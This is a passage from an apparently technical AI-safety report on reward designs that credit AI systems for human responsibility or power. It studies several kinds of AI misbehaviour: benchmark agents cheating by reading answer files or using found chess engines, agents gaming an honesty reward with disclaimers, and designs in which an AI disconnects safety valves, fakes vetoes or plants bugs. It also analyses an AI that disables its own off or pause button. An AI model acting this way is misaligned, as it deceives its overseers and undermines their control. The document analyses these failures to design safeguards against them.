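Even this simple example needed a correction, because the simulation ends when the forest burns. If the agent starts the fire early, the arsonist never gets a chance to act, and the data make it look as though the agent can control the arsonist. Herlau avoided this by basing blame on whether the agent's actions make an event happen sooner. A responsibility reward has a similar problem, because the AI's actions affect the evidence about who caused what.

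In Mu and Najib's model, each agent loses $\lambda$ times its own share of responsibility. They show how to calculate a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, but they report no experiment. In their example, two cars meet at a snowy junction. The first car gets 3 for braking and 2 for driving on, while the second gets 1 for braking and 3 for driving on. If they crash, the first loses 3 and the second loses 1. In the equilibrium they publish for $\lambda = 10$, the first car brakes 42% of the time and the second brakes 62.5% of the time.

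These percentages are doubtful. The formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility for a crash when neither brakes, but elsewhere the paper gives shares of 0.64 and 0.24 for that case. Recalculating from the paper's definition of the shares and its stated payoffs gives a different result, in which the first car always brakes. If the second car drives on, its share of responsibility is 0.08. Braking would remove that share but reduce its expected payoff by 1.92, so it brakes only if $\lambda$ exceeds 24. The risk of a crash then falls from 20% to 12%, so a large enough penalty for an agent's own responsibility makes the junction safer.

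Rewarding an AI for someone else's responsibility can make it act less safely. Suppose the first car is an AI and the second is a human who always brakes. If both brake, the human's share of responsibility for a safe crossing is 0.24, and the risk of a crash is 12%. If the AI drives on, the human's share rises to 0.4, because only the human's braking can now prevent a crash, and the risk rises to 60%. An AI that adds $\lambda$ times the human's share to its payoff gains by driving on once $\lambda$ exceeds about 15. Responsibility is calculated here as it was for Mu and Najib's agents, but this reward doesn't produce their good behaviour.

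Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, prove a more general result about agents that avoid responsibility. The agents share a goal but don't know one another's plans and may be unable to communicate. An agent is *passively responsible* for a failure if it could have prevented the failure by acting differently while everyone else did the same. If every agent chooses a plan that could never make it passively responsible for failure, the group achieves its goal whenever the goal is achievable.

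Such plans don't always exist. Two people who meet in a corridor and can't signal to each other may collide whichever side each chooses, and either could then have prevented the collision by choosing the other side. But where the plans exist, avoiding responsibility for failure makes agents reliable. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends the idea to agents with several goals, such as a robot that must water plants, empty bins and clean windows in a shopping centre. It shows that an agent can minimise its expected responsibility by following two standard rules for good decisions. The agent should never choose a strategy if another is at least as good in every case and better in some, and it should minimise regret about what it could have achieved.

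These results don't apply to an AI trying to make a human responsible for success. A human is passively responsible for a success if they could have turned it into a failure. An AI trying to avoid responsibility for a leak keeps the automatic valves connected, but one trying to make the operator passively responsible for stopping the leak disconnects them.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train language models with a reward for causal contribution. *CRoS* (2026) describes a bonus that rises with the influence of a model's written reasoning on its final answer, and reports improvements in accuracy and in how faithfully the reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. The model gets the bonus only if the answer is right, and a responsibility reward could include the same condition. But the *CRoS* bonus rewards a model for relying on its own reasoning, so there is no human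 contribution for the model to inflate.

### How often agents game scores

An AI might not game the measure even if doing so would raise its reward. The best current evidence on how readily agents take such opportunities comes from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine AI agents on ten kinds of task. Most of the tasks implied that the agent should do its own work but contained a clue to a shortcut, such as the location of a file with the answers. Overall cheating scores, roughly the percentage of attempts that involved cheating, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

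In one simulated work test, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein. After the checker rejected seven designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command.

The results varied a lot with the instructions. The table shows how four agents' scores changed when Phan and colleagues added a one-line reminder to the prompt.

| Reminder | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
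|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| To do its own work | 22.0% | 79.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Not to cheat | 17.0% | 58.9% | 13.1% | 2.8% |

The description of the goal also mattered. In a chess test, Dean Valentine (2026) told agents that the test would measure their ability to beat the best chess programs, which they can't do by their own play. When Phan and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine it found in its environment in 90% of games, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 30%. When they changed one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%, though each figure is based on only 20 games.

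These rates don't predict how often an AI would game a responsibility reward. Phan and colleagues planted the opportunities to cheat, and on some tasks honest work could not pass the checker. For instance, the checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejected the correct number of pieces. An AI with a responsibility reward would have less reason to cheat, because honest coaching also earns reward, even if a keypress earns more.

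Telling an AI not to cheat might help less here, though, because asking a person to press "send" doesn't break an obvious rule the way reading another candidate's answers does. It may even seem considerate. A designer would have to explain which requests for human involvement count as cheating.

Tests on a weaker model could also give false reassurance. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and cheated less often when they found one. But more capable models don't always cheat more, since Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, had the lowest score of the nine.

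CheatBench tests agents after training, whereas a responsibility reward would shape an AI during training. Phan and colleagues mention a closer parallel from Anthropic, which rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They don't report how often this happened. Adding a disclaimer is an easy way to signal honesty, much as a keypress is an easy way to signal human control. Phan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in which training on deliberately vulnerable tasks produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulations to get higher rewards. Gaming that begins with harmless keypresses might likewise spread to more serious behaviour, though nobody has tested this.

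An AI trained on $J$ might also game the measure without deciding to cheat. If it sometimes asks a person for a keypress and sometimes coaches them, and the keypress earns more reward, training will make requests for keypresses more common. Such an AI could avoid every planted shortcut in CheatBench and still leave people only the task of pressing "send".

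## Ways to remove the incentive

If training makes whatever earns more reward more common, an instruction not to game the measure will not be enough, and the designer has to change the reward so that gaming doesn't pay. Several repairs achieve this for some of the exploits. (Calculations without a named source are again the report's own.)

### A minimum success rate

The simplest repair is to stop trading success for responsibility. The designer sets a floor $f$ and lets the AI raise the human's score only by plans that succeed at least that often:

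$$\max_a \; E[\mathrm{dr}_H] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge f.$$

In the valve example, a 99.9% floor on the success rate rules out disconnecting even one automatic valve, since that would lower the rate from 99.975% to 99.5%. It also rules out planting a bug that the programmer fixes only 90% of the time. But the AI can still put both valves on standby. That keeps the success rate at 99.975% and gives the operator a score of 0.9, the highest of any permitted design, even if the valves override an operator who deliberately leaves the water running. Narrow votes, extra buttons and harmless malformed input don't lower the success rate either, so the floor doesn't rule them out.

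A floor can even favour the fake veto. Suppose at least 99.5% of reports must go out. A human with a real veto who presses "send" 99% of the time falls below the floor, while the fake veto meets it because every report goes out. The designer could count stopping a bad report as a success, but would then need to know which reports are bad.

The floor also has to vary by task. Coaching someone through a repair worked 80% of the time, and the operator without automatic valves succeeded 90% of the time. Any single floor low enough to allow the coaching would also allow the AI to disconnect the valves.

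The AI also has no reason to do better than the floor. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a driver whose company reimburses road tolls up to a fixed budget, so the driver has no incentive to spend less. An AI would treat reliability above the floor the same way. If the floor is 99% and standby is impossible, the AI disconnects one valve permanently and the other on about one day in 19, which brings average success down to exactly 99%.

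### Instrumental control incentives

A floor limits the damage but leaves the AI with a reason to interfere with backups. To remove that reason, a designer first has to find its source. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Agent Incentives*, using *causal influence diagrams*. These are structural causal models drawn as graphs, with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward (which they call utility).

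An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ if it can change its reward by changing $X$. The formal definition separates the effect through $X$ from all the others. Let $U$ be the agent's total reward, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$ while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. There is an incentive over $X$ if, for some $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

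$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U],$$

given what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the reward. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts change users' opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to shape opinions.

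For the valves, let $D$ be the AI's decision and $B$ the state of the automatic valves. Two paths run through $B$:

$$D \to B \to \text{success} \to \text{reward}, \qquad D \to B \to \text{operator's score} \to \text{reward}.$$

When $\lambda = 1$ and the AI can choose only between parallel valves and none, it disconnects both valves and expects a reward of 1.8, compared with about 1.32 if it keeps them connected. This difference shows that the incentive exists. The path through success gives the AI a reason to keep the valves, but the path through the score gives it a stronger reason to remove them. The graph alone can't show which reason is stronger, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

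*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions. An intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable. A designer can therefore look for the incentive before training anything.

Shortening the period over which the AI collects reward would remove some of these incentives. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent's action earns only the immediate reward and an approval score. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state but none over later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. An AI trained this way gains nothing by disconnecting a valve today to raise the operator's score in next month's leak, or by sending malformed input for weeks to make it seem normal. It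 would also get no credit for coaching whose benefits appear next month, unless the approval score took them into account. It could still disconnect a valve for an immediate gain.

### Scoring against default backups

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes cutting the unwanted path in the reward calculation, without altering the world. A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects along some paths and ignores those along others. For the ignored paths, the calculation uses the values the variables would have had under a default action.

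In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river, and the long path earns a reward of only 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person's position stayed the same, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

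For the valves, the designer wants to ignore only the path from the backups to the score. If $a$ is the AI's action and $\bar a$ the default, the objective becomes

$$J_{\text{path}} = E\big[V(a, B_a)\big] + \lambda\, E\big[\mathrm{dr}_H(a, B_{\bar a})\big].$$

Success depends on the valves as they really are, and the operator's score depends on the valves as they would have been by default. If both automatic valves run in parallel by default, the results are these:

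| Design | Success | Ordinary score | Score with default backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valves in parallel | 0.99975 | 0.9 × 0.351 ≈ 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Both valves on standby | 0.99975 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| Both valves disconnected | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.316 |

Disconnecting the valves now lowers the AI's score by 0.09975, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Standby gains the AI nothing in itself, so the AI would choose that design only if it made the plant work better. The AI still has some reason to train the operator, because raising the operator's reliability from 90% to 99% would raise the score by about 0.03.

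The designer has to cut the right arrow. If the calculation also used the default valves for success, it would give a success rate of 99.975% even with both valves disconnected, and the AI would have no reason to keep them connected.

The default is also hard to choose. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing it at its present value. Freezing works for a plant that already has two automatic valves, but a new plant that an AI is designing has no present value to freeze. Freezing also doesn't help with an email the AI hasn't written yet, because the designer has to decide which colleagues the AI would normally have copied in.

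Any fixed default removes the gain from disconnecting valves, but the choice of default affects what else the AI has reason to do. If the default is no backups, the operator scores 0.9 under every design in the table. The training is then worth 0.09 instead of 0.03, but the score measures only how often the operator acts, so someone whose act made no difference could get full credit.

A path-specific objective also does nothing about trivial acts. Suppose that by default the AI sends the finished report itself. The human's keypress then scores 1/2 whether or not the AI keeps its permission to send, so the AI keeps it, sends the report and asks for a keypress. The path-specific objective has therefore replaced a real veto with a keypress that has no effect. This strategy gives $J = 10 + 0.495\lambda$. If the AI would also have done the repair by default, coaching gives $8 + 0.4\lambda$, which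 is lower for every $\lambda$.

The method also requires a correct causal graph. A designer might include the valves but forget that the operator can telephone a colleague, which leaves the AI a reason to keep the line busy. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers know some of the arrows in the graph because they built the agent and its objective, but that such graphs are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. An AI that rewires a plant changes these relations. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't determine path-specific effects. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

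Even a correct calculation removes only the motive for an effect, and the effect can still occur. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader concept of incentive because control incentives leave out side effects, including those that every optimal policy would have. Farquhar and colleagues found such effects in a simulated recommender system. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because users came to like whatever they saw. An assistant might likewise leave colleagues off an email simply because a shorter list is quicker to write.

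### The refusal-and-slip test

The equation for the standby valve treated an operator who dozes off and one who decides to leave the water running as the same. A test that separates them can rule out several exploits without any degree of responsibility. (The test is the report's own, though it draws on earlier work about shutting AI systems down.)

Let the human do one of three things: act, slip or refuse. A slip is an unintended failure, such as forgetting or pressing the wrong key. A refusal is a clear decision that the outcome should not happen. A design passes if

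$$\Pr(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{refuse})) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{slip})) \approx 1,$$

where $do$ means that the tester makes the human refuse or slip and lets the rest of the system respond as it normally would.

Two parallel automatic valves stop the leak 99.75% of the time after either a slip or a refusal by the operator. With both valves disconnected, the leak continues in either case. The only design that passes has the valves wait for the operator and stay open after a clear refusal, so they stop 99.75% of leaks after a slip and none after a refusal.

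| Design or exploit | Outcome fails after a refusal | Outcome survives a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Backups disconnected | Yes | No |
| Backups that ignore refusals | No | Yes |
| Standby backups that respect refusals | Yes | Yes |
| "Send" button with a real veto | Yes | No |
| Fake veto | No | Yes |
| Nine buttons, with the AI sending anyway | No | Yes |
| Vote that the AI arranges around its forecast | Only if the AI didn't foresee the refusal | No |
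| Malformed input sent only after a check is in place | No | Yes |
| Planted bug | Yes | No |
| Planted bug that the AI fixes if the programmer misses it | Yes | Yes |

The vote example shows that the way of testing matters. The AI gave the human the casting vote only in the 90 cases out of 100 where it expected agreement. If a tester made the human vote no every time, the plan would fail in those 90 cases, even though none of the human's ten real refusals changed the outcome.

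*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that people may need to switch off. An *obedient* system would shut down if someone made the human request it. A weaker condition requires the system to obey only the requests that people actually make. The rigged vote fails both conditions, but by very different margins. A fake veto satisfies the weaker condition as long as nobody refuses, so a tester should check both real and staged refusals.

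In the last row of the table, the AI plants a bug, lets the programmer fix it, repairs it quietly if the programmer misses it, and leaves it alone if the programmer says to. The test can't detect that the AI created the problem, because it concerns what follows from the human's conduct. A designer needs a separate rule against introducing faults.

The right response to a slip also depends on the task. If an operator forgets to close a valve, the automatic one should close, but sending a report that a reviewer forgot to approve would treat silence as consent. For approvals, the slip to guard against is approving a bad report by mistake. A second check, or a period in which the sender can recall the report, would help keep the client from relying on it. Some refusals shouldn't take effect. For example, an operator shouldn't be able to keep the automatic valves open if a leak endangers the neighbours.

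The most serious gap is that people may lack the information they need to refuse. Carey and Everitt address part of this by requiring *vigilance*, which means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given the information available, letting the system continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Carey and Everitt also require that the system be *cautious*, meaning that a shutdown never leaves people worse off in expectation than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, an AI could make itself indispensable, so that a sensible person would never switch it off. An AI that delivers a report two minutes before the deadline similarly discourages refusal, because refusing would mean missing the deadline. Carey and Everitt prove that a system has a non-negative expected value for the human if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant.

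But someone can be vigilant and still know very little. Suppose sending a sound report is worth 10, sending a bad one is worth −100, and one in 20 is bad. A reviewer who can't tell them apart expects $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$ from sending each report. Approving them all is the right decision given that information, so the reviewer counts as vigilant even though every bad report goes out. Carey and Everitt note that more information lets people stay vigilant with fewer shutdowns, but the definition doesn't require the AI to provide it. They also say that an earlier proposal called *causal indifference*, a kind of path-specific objective, gives the AI no incentive to inform the human properly.

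A designer could close part of the gap by planting bad reports and measuring how many people refuse. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, only 13.6% of testers refused, so that system would fail the test even if it always obeyed them. With this addition, the test works better as a condition for using a design than as a score to maximise, because an AI that earned more reward for each decision people could refuse would have an incentive to ask them about decisions nobody cares about.

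### Rewarding what people can achieve

Responsibility concerns what a person has already caused. A designer could instead reward the AI for what people are able to bring about, regardless of who ends up doing it. The assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained for programmers is an early example with language models. To decide where the assistant should stop, they used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation of human-written code was. Ellis and colleagues report that participants deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted from this assistant than from the baseline. The assistant also raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with a conventionally trained assistant.

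That method relies on predictability as a stand-in for choice. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure more directly how many goals a person can attain. They developed the measure further in August 2026. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_h(g)$ be the probability that person $h$ would attain it by trying, discounted for delay. With the setting they favour, the person's power in bits is

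$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^2.$$

Someone who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has one bit of power, and someone who can choose among eight has three bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If someone can achieve each of four goals with a probability of 1/2, the squares sum to 1 and the person's power is zero. The AI needs a model of how people behave when they have various goals, but it doesn't try to guess which goal a person actually has.

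Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from stated principles and prove that these determine most of the formula. They combine people's power as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, nothing the AI gives to one other person with one bit can compensate for taking away someone's last bit. A full version of the objective also combines power over time and across uncertain futures. Because it counts everyone, an assistant would have less reason to shut out colleagues than under a reward for a single user.

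This metric handles trivial acts much better than a responsibility score does. A "send" button gives a person at most one bit, while a choice among eight possible analyses gives three. The AI can also earn more reward by informing people, because a reviewer who can recognise a bad report is better able to stop it from going out.

In the valve example, suppose the operator may want the leak to stop or the water to keep running, and slips in 10% of attempts to close the valve. Ignoring delay, the operator's power is about 0 bits with two automatic valves that ignore refusals, 0.86 with no automatic valves, and nearly 1 with standby valves that respect refusals. The best design is therefore the same under this metric as under the refusal-and-slip test. But if the AI can't build that design and power replaces responsibility in $J$, it still gains from disconnecting the automatic valves once $\lambda$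 exceeds about 0.12. The full metric would raise this threshold because it also counts goals that a flood puts out of reach later.

The improvement is clearer for extra confirmations. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time and an AI that can ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. With a discount of 1% per step, obeying at once gives each goal a value of 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96 by catching mistakes, but asking eight times lowers it to 0.80 because the delays and mistaken answers add up. Heitzig and Potham find that one confirmation is best, whereas under the averaged responsibility score every extra confirmation raised the human's share.

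The AI also has a reason to make binding commitments about how it will respond to people, because they can plan better when they know what it will do. In the fake veto, by contrast, the AI gained from secrecy.

The experimental evidence is slight. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained an AI in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The AI didn't know where the person wanted to go and received no reward for getting them there. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The designer of a responsibility reward would want this kind of help, because the person then walks to the goal. But the experiment used only one layout and one person, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

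Results with empowerment, a related measure, suggest that the choice of objective matters more as assistants become more capable. Yang and colleagues tested some assistants that could freeze the bystander. Among these, the one that inferred the user's goal did harm most often, in 96% of layouts, and the one that maximised the user's empowerment did harm least often, in 27%. The researchers suspect that the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already treated the bystander's moves as random. The less capable assistants, which had to push boxes around the grid themselves, did similar harm under both objectives.

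Heitzig and Potham list several unwelcome side effects of their metric. While helping people, the AI may gain more power for itself, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It may also give people false beliefs about how others will behave if that helps them coordinate better. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between how people expect one another to behave and how the AI expects them to behave.

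The AI may also resist being switched off. In one analysis, it usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because it couldn't help them once destroyed. It may disable the pause button too if it considers its help valuable enough. In one calculation, a person has 100 units of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it at any step is below about 1 in 11. An AI that maximises human power could therefore fail the refusal test when someone wants to refuse the AI itself.

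People can also become dependent on an AI, with a lot of power through it and very little without it. Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI plan as if it might break down or start working against people. How much this helps depends on the assumed risk. Suppose an operator whose AI carries out every command reaches a goal 99% of the time when the AI works and 50% of the time when it fails. With an AI that coaches the operator instead, the figures are 95% and 90%. Coaching is better only if the chance of failure exceeds about 9%, which is far higher than most engineers would estimate for a reliable system, so the designer might have to overstate the risk on purpose.

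Another option in the 2026 paper is to use power as a constraint. The AI would help its user as usual but could take only actions that keep people's long-term power from falling below its present level. That would remove the reason to keep increasing the metric, although the AI would still depend on the same model of people and their goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and ask others to try to break the whole approach.

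### Auditing instead of rewarding

A designer can also calculate responsibility scores without putting them in the reward. If an operator's average score rises from 0.316 to 0.9 in a month, an auditor can ask what happened to the automatic valves. The operator may have taken over a job that nobody else could do, or someone may have disconnected the valves or put them on standby. The auditor can't tell which from the score, but can inspect the valves, stage a refusal and a slip, and talk to the operator.

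In an audit, a rise in measured responsibility can be as worrying as a fall. Nobody has to decide in advance how much success to give up for a point of responsibility, and an auditor can compare measures that disagree. A reviewer with a degree of responsibility of 1 and an entropy score near zero may be rubber-stamping, or may agree with a good AI. Planting errors would help the auditor tell which is happening.

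*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) takes a similar position on measuring the power of AI agents themselves. It proposes empowerment as a way to evaluate agents without giving them specific goals, but warns that optimising for it can encourage agents to game the metric. It recommends using the metric alongside task success and explicit safety checks.

The main objection is that people optimise audited scores too. Suppose one training run in 20 produces an AI that asks for empty keypresses, and that such an AI gets the highest audit score. A developer who trains one model has a 5% chance of releasing such an AI, but a developer who trains 20 and releases the top scorer has a 64% chance, even though no model was rewarded for its score. The same thing happens more slowly if managers reward teams for good audits, or if engineers adjust the training until the score improves.

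*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will produce a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, which can include the whole course of events. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. A responsibility score with ten patches is still such an objective. The theorem concerns extremely capable systems, and the paper also shows that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount can give valuable results. The theorem does not cover rules that judge actions directly, such as a ban on disconnecting a safety valve without permission.

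Using the score to audit models should be safer than training on it, because choosing among 20 models puts much less pressure on the score than millions of rewarded attempts do. Audits can still be gamed, but an organisation can reduce the pressure further by keeping the auditors separate from the people who choose which model to release, and by changing the planted errors and staged refusals between audits. It can also use an unusual score only to decide what to investigate. A developer who learns that the auditors found a disconnected valve can reconnect it, but one who learns only that the score was too low has a reason to look for whatever raises it.
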